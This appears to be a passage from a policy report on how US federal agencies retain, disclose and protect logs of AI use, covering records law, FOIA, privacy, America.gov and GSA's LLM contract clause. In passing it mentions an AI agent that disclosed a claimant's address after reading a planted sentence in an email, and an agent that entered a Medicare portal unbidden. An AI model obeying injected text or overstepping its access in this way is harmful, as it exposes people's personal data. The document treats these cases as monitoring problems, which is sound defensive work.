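The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions. Agencies can destroy a federal record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Using AI doesn't in itself create a federal record. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memorandum of 21 August 2026, information is a record only if the agency made or received it in the course of public business and has preserved it, or has good reason to, as evidence of the agency's activities or for the value of its content.

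Whether the material is a record therefore depends largely on what happens to it afterwards. Besides the four factors listed earlier, such as relying on the material in a decision or circulating it, an agency should consider whether it controls the material and whether it has business or legal reasons to keep it. Qflow's *NARA's AI Records Guidance (AC 11.2026)* (2026), a blog post by a records-software vendor, treats any one of the four factors as enough to create a record. The memorandum is less definite and leaves the decision to each agency.

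A transitory record is one that an agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for financial or legal obligations. The agency can delete it as soon as nobody needs it. An intermediary record is one that the agency uses to create a later record, and the agency can delete it once the later record exists.

The table applies these rules to three things that the contracting officer from the earlier examples might do.

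| What the officer does | Probable status | When records rules allow deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what other agencies pay for cleaning, and never uses the answer | Not a record | At any time, without a schedule |
| Saves a prompt for comparing bids on a shared drive and sends it to two colleagues, who use it that week | A record, probably transitory | When nobody needs it any more |
| Puts an AI summary in the procurement file, and her supervisor relies on it to reject a bid | A record | When the schedule for procurement files allows |

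In the third case, the status of the prompt behind the summary is less clear. If the agency captured the prompt, it might count as an intermediary record, which the agency could destroy once the summary existed. But a losing bidder who suspected a slanted question would want to see it. The department could avoid the problem by requiring staff to file the prompts behind such decisions with the results.

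The first case resembles a National Archives scenario in which an employee turns on a tool's history feature in case she needs her early research again. Her history is probably a personal file, and some tools would let her turn the feature off. A U.S. Army (2025) memorandum warned that people could use AI to circumvent records, privacy and information-request rules on a large scale. *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA* (Edwards, 2025) reports that Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, signed the memorandum. If an agency relied on employees' own histories, the people it might need to investigate could decide what to keep, so its security log has to be separate.

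### One log, two retention periods

OMB's security rules require agencies to keep the logs they cover searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least twelve, whether or not the logs are federal records. An officer can delete an unused query from her own history the same day, but the agency must keep the security log's entry about it for at least a year. If the agency's logging plan includes the text of prompts, it must keep the text of her query too.

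According to the National Archives, an agency can keep a log of everything its employees do on an AI platform without making the log a federal record. The log becomes a record if, for example, the agency captures part of it and uses it to investigate someone. Suppose an employee uses the platform on 10 January 2027, and in June security staff copy five months of her AI log into an investigation file. The minimum period for keeping the January entry for security purposes ends on 10 January 2028. The agency can then delete the original, but it must keep the copy for as long as the schedule for investigation files requires.

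If the investigators had saved only a link to the original, automatic deletion would have removed their evidence. Storing only one copy of repeated text, as described earlier, carries a similar risk, so the software has to check that no investigation file still depends on a passage before deleting it.

The memorandum doesn't say whether routine monitoring also turns a log into a record. An agency that uses software to scan every entry for attacks is arguably using the log for official business, but it could also argue that an entry becomes a record only when an analyst acts on it. If the whole log is a record, the agency can't easily treat it as transitory, because OMB requires it to keep the log for more than 180 days. But the National Archives lists schedules that cover some user logs and system access logs, so the agency may still have a lawful way to delete the log.

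Training detection software on old logs could delay their deletion for longer. Under the memorandum, copies of agency records used to train AI are likely to be records themselves. But the government-wide schedules don't cover data that an agency keeps separately for training, so the agency needs its own approved schedule before it can delete that data. Without one, it could have to keep a collection of sensitive prompts after deleting the log they came from.

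### Information requests and lawsuits

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request agency records, subject to exemptions for matters such as personal privacy, confidential business information and internal deliberation. Whether an AI log is an "agency record" under FOIA is a separate question from whether it is a record under the Federal Records Act.

The closest parallel is *Cause of Action Institute v. OMB*, a case about the web browsing histories of senior officials at OMB and the Agriculture Department. The Agriculture Department had refused to release its officials' histories, arguing that it lacked sufficient control over them because it had not integrated them into its record system. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2021 that the histories were not agency records, partly because the agencies had not used them.

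An unread AI log looks much like an unread browsing history, so an agency could make the same argument about it. The argument is weaker for sessions that analysts have opened, and weaker still for those in an investigation file. An agency that makes more use of its AI logs may therefore have to search more of them when a request arrives.

An agency that receives a FOIA request for AI logs has to find the relevant sessions, remove exempt material and stop any scheduled deletion of records that the request covers. A request for "all prompts about the cleaning contract" could mean reading hundreds of sessions line by line, because a single prompt may mix a bidder's confidential prices with an ordinary question about dates. If FOIA staff use AI for the search, the agency may also decide to keep their search prompts in the case file. The National Archives gives this example because the agency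 may later have to describe its search in a sworn declaration.

As Qflow points out, a prompt that isn't a federal record can still be evidence in a lawsuit, and the National Archives memorandum doesn't cover the disclosure of electronic evidence. Once an agency reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant material whatever its usual retention period. If the losing bidder threatens to sue after eleven months, the department must suspend deletion of the sessions about that contract, but if the bidder first complains after thirteen months, the department may already have lawfully deleted them.

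Lawyers also have to know where the copies are. *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) says that much of what AI tools produce either disappears by design or survives somewhere the organisation didn't expect. In the contracting case, copies could be in the officer's chat history, the security log, a backup and the vendor's servers. An instruction that reached only the records office could miss three of these four copies.

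### The privacy cost of keeping the text

Logging the content of AI interactions creates a second store of personal data, often without the access rules that protect the original records. A caseworker who asks an AI system for help with a letter may paste in a claimant's diagnosis, debts and address. The benefits system limits who can open the claimant's file, but a security analyst can read the same details in the log.

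Prompts also reveal what employees are thinking. An employee might ask whether her supervisor's conduct is worth reporting to the inspector general, or how much leave she could take for a medical condition. Her supervisor shouldn't be able to read either question in the log.

GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) summarises the main laws. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how agencies collect, use and disclose personal information in a "system of records". Agencies must publish a notice for each system, describing the data and its intended "routine" uses. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency develops or buys technology that collects identifiable information.

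A system of records is a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another personal identifier. An AI log could well qualify if analysts search it by employee name, but might not if they search the same text only by session number. An agency therefore needs to know how its analysts actually search before deciding which notice it must give.

Publishing a notice doesn't guarantee that an agency will use the data narrowly. Experts consulted by GAO warned that the exemption for routine uses could let agencies use data in AI more extensively than intended. Agencies and OMB have considerable discretion over what qualifies. The experts also warned about agencies reusing data for new purposes. Using a security log to rank staff by how often they asked for help would be one example.

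Twelve experts on a three-day GAO panel identified thirteen privacy challenges. GAO judged that OMB guidance could address ten of them. It found that, as of January 2026, the guidance fully addressed two: the need for a skilled workforce and the difficulty of applying privacy protections at scale. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that the guidance partially addressed the other eight.

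GAO's assessment concerns AI in general and predates OMB's May 2026 logging memorandum. But one of the eight gaps applies directly to logs, because the experts said it was hard to evaluate AI models without collecting, and possibly exposing, sensitive information. An agency that reads transcripts to check whether its assistant mishandles personal data has to handle that data itself. GAO recommended that OMB specify the known privacy risks, and provide more guidance or help agencies share what works. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

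Agencies may also lack the expertise to fill the gaps themselves. In 2022, privacy officials at 20 of the 24 largest agencies told GAO they found it challenging to apply privacy requirements to new technologies, including AI. Thirteen of the 20 blamed a lack of guidance or knowledge.

It is an open question whether monitoring changes how federal employees use AI. Employees who know that someone might read their prompts could become more careful, use AI less, or move to an unapproved tool on their own phones. In each case the log would show fewer sensitive prompts, so the agency couldn't tell from the log alone which had happened. An agency could introduce content logging in some offices before others, then compare the offices' use of the approved tool and their network traffic to outside AI tools. Because this comparison would miss use on personal phones, the agency would also have reason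 to survey staff anonymously.

### America.gov and central records

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single place where members of the public can type questions about government services into a federal AI system. It uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and the administration expects to add passport renewal and Medicare enrolment later this year.

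The National Law Review (2026) reports that, under the order that established America.gov, agencies keep custody and control of their own records, and the site is not intended to create a central system of records about individuals. It adds that access to many agencies through one conversational portal will still raise practical questions under the Privacy Act.

Someone might ask the portal about disability benefits, bankruptcy and a passport in a single day. The benefits agency would keep its own file, but the portal would hold a log of all three questions if it recorded conversations. Users sign in through Login.gov, the government's shared login service. If staff could search the conversations by account, the log might meet the Privacy Act's definition of a system of records, regardless of what the order's drafters intended.

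GSA runs the portal with OMB and the National Design Studio, and agencies must send GSA and OMB data on usage and performance. That data could be counts or transcripts, which have very different consequences for privacy. OMB's implementing memorandum, due by 28 December 2026, would be a good place to specify which kind agencies must send and how long the portal may keep a conversation.

### What a vendor can see that the agency can't

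When a vendor runs the model, the agency can log the prompts it sends and the answers it receives. The vendor may also see its own safety alerts, working steps it doesn't pass on to the agency, and similar behaviour by other customers' agents. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare breach in its own records.

The vendor's copy may also fall outside federal records law. Under the National Archives memorandum, an agency hasn't necessarily "received" information that only a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude retains. The information is more likely to count as received once the agency downloads it or captures it in its own system for official use.

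Two years earlier, in EPIC's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024), Enid Zhou, senior counsel at the digital rights group, raised a practical question: whether an agency could access and search material in a company's storage to answer a FOIA request. An agency's ability to do so depends largely on its contract with the company.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA addressed this with a clause called "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". Industry heavily criticised the first draft, from March 2026, as too broad. GSA published a narrower draft for comment in June and issued the final clause on 28 September.

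The clause took effect on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It is a class deviation, a change that GSA's contracting offices apply before formal rulemaking, though some law firms call it a final rule. GSA has promised formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, so the wording could still change.

| Subject | What the contractor must do | What the agency still has to arrange |
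|---|---|---|
| Logs | Provide a summary of the steps the system records, and an administrative audit trail that software can collect | Connecting the audit trail to its own log store |
| Model's reasoning | Nothing beyond the summary of recorded steps | Other evidence of why an agent acted |
| Retention | Delete government data when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise | Copying what it needs before then |
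| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours of discovery, then daily until the incident is over | Somebody to receive the report at weekends |
| Use of government data | Keep it separate from other customers' data, and not train models on it without authorisation | Checking that the contractor complies |

The audit trail is the most useful item for a security operations center because it can feed an agency's detection software automatically. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) also lists audit logging and encrypted transmission among the required procedures. But MeriTalk reports no minimum period for keeping the trail. If a contract ends on 30 September, OMB's minimum may require an entry from August to be kept for another eleven months. The agency should copy the log continuously, since a vendor about to lose the work has little reason to help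 with a last-minute transfer.

The final version of the clause also excludes metadata and logs from "Data Outputs", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Since government data consists of inputs and outputs, the rules on ownership and training may not cover a vendor's record of who used the system and when. Such a record could show that a fraud office was unusually busy the week before a raid. A prompt is an input, so it presumably stays protected even inside a log, but it is less clear whether an answer stored in a log does. Agencies could clarify how these rules apply to logs in individual contracts.

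The 72 hours start when the contractor discovers the incident, so the deadline doesn't limit how long discovery takes. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor may also depend on its model supplier for news of incidents and changes. If the supplier waited ten days to tell the contractor, the agency might not hear until day 13. The clause requires contractors to pass applicable duties on to companies that handle government data, with some exceptions, so agencies should ask to see each supplier's reporting deadline.

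Many systems will remain outside the clause for now. It applies to new GSA solicitations, although contracting officers can add it to earlier contracts. The AI model must be a material feature of what the government buys, so a case-management product with an incidental summary button may be exempt. The clause also would not help an agency against an agent it had not bought. Services Australia, for example, had apparently not bought the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

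Agencies should also ask who at the vendor can read their prompts. The June draft contained "eyes off" requirements for handling data, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026). MeriTalk's summary of the final clause mentions limits on access but no "eyes off" requirement.

### Limiting who can read the text

Redaction before storage gives the strongest privacy protection, because nobody can leak text that the agency no longer has. It also harms investigations the most. In the benefits example, the analyst recognised the attack because the case number in the agent's search matched the one in the e-mail. If software had replaced both numbers with "[case number]", the analyst could not have matched them or known whose address the agent had disclosed.

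The software could instead replace each number with a code that is always the same for that number, so investigators could still match entries that contain it. An ordinary hash would be a poor choice for Social Security numbers because there are only a billion nine-digit numbers, and a computer testing ten million a second would try them all in 100 seconds. The agency would need to include a secret key in the calculation and keep that key from analysts. Passwords are better suited to full redaction, since an investigator usually needs to know only that one was there.

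An agency can keep the full text of AI interactions but restrict who reads it by encrypting the content and giving the key to another office, such as the privacy office. Analysts can still search the metadata. This arrangement slows investigations. If the key holder works 40 hours a week and flags arrive evenly around the clock, 76% of flags will arrive when nobody can release the text. An agency that needs to stop AI agents quickly would have to put a key holder on call. Detection software that reads prompts must either read them before they are encrypted or have its own key, which an attacker could steal.

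Keys also help with deletion. If the agency encrypts each month's content with a separate key, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. But a lawsuit about one session would require the agency to keep the whole month's key, or copy that session out before destroying the key.

Letting reviewers open content only after a flag protects nearly all employees from casual reading. In the earlier illustration, two filters left 368 flags among 34 million interactions, so reviewers would open about one interaction in 92,000. With only the first filter, they would open about one in 1,000. More accurate detection therefore protects employees' privacy and saves reviewers time.

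If investigators could read only the sessions that software flagged, they couldn't look for harm that no rule anticipated, and the agency couldn't estimate how much the software missed. The agency could allow exceptions for random samples, with names hidden, and for approved searches. For instance, after finding a planted sentence in one email, an analyst could have software search every session for the same words and return only the matching sessions.

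Logging reviewers' access to prompts barely hinders an investigation. Each time someone opens a prompt, the system records who opened it, when, and which flag they were reviewing. Without such a log, a reviewer could look up a neighbour's benefits claim or a colleague's medical question with little risk of getting caught. Someone outside the reviewers' chain of command has to check the entries, though a sample would be enough for routine cases.

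The log of reviewers' access also shows whom the agency is investigating, so it needs its own restrictions. If CISA's leadership had been able to read such a log when DHS reviewed the uploads by CISA's acting director, he could have seen which of his files investigators had opened. In cases involving senior officials, it would be safer for the parent department or the inspector general to hold the log.
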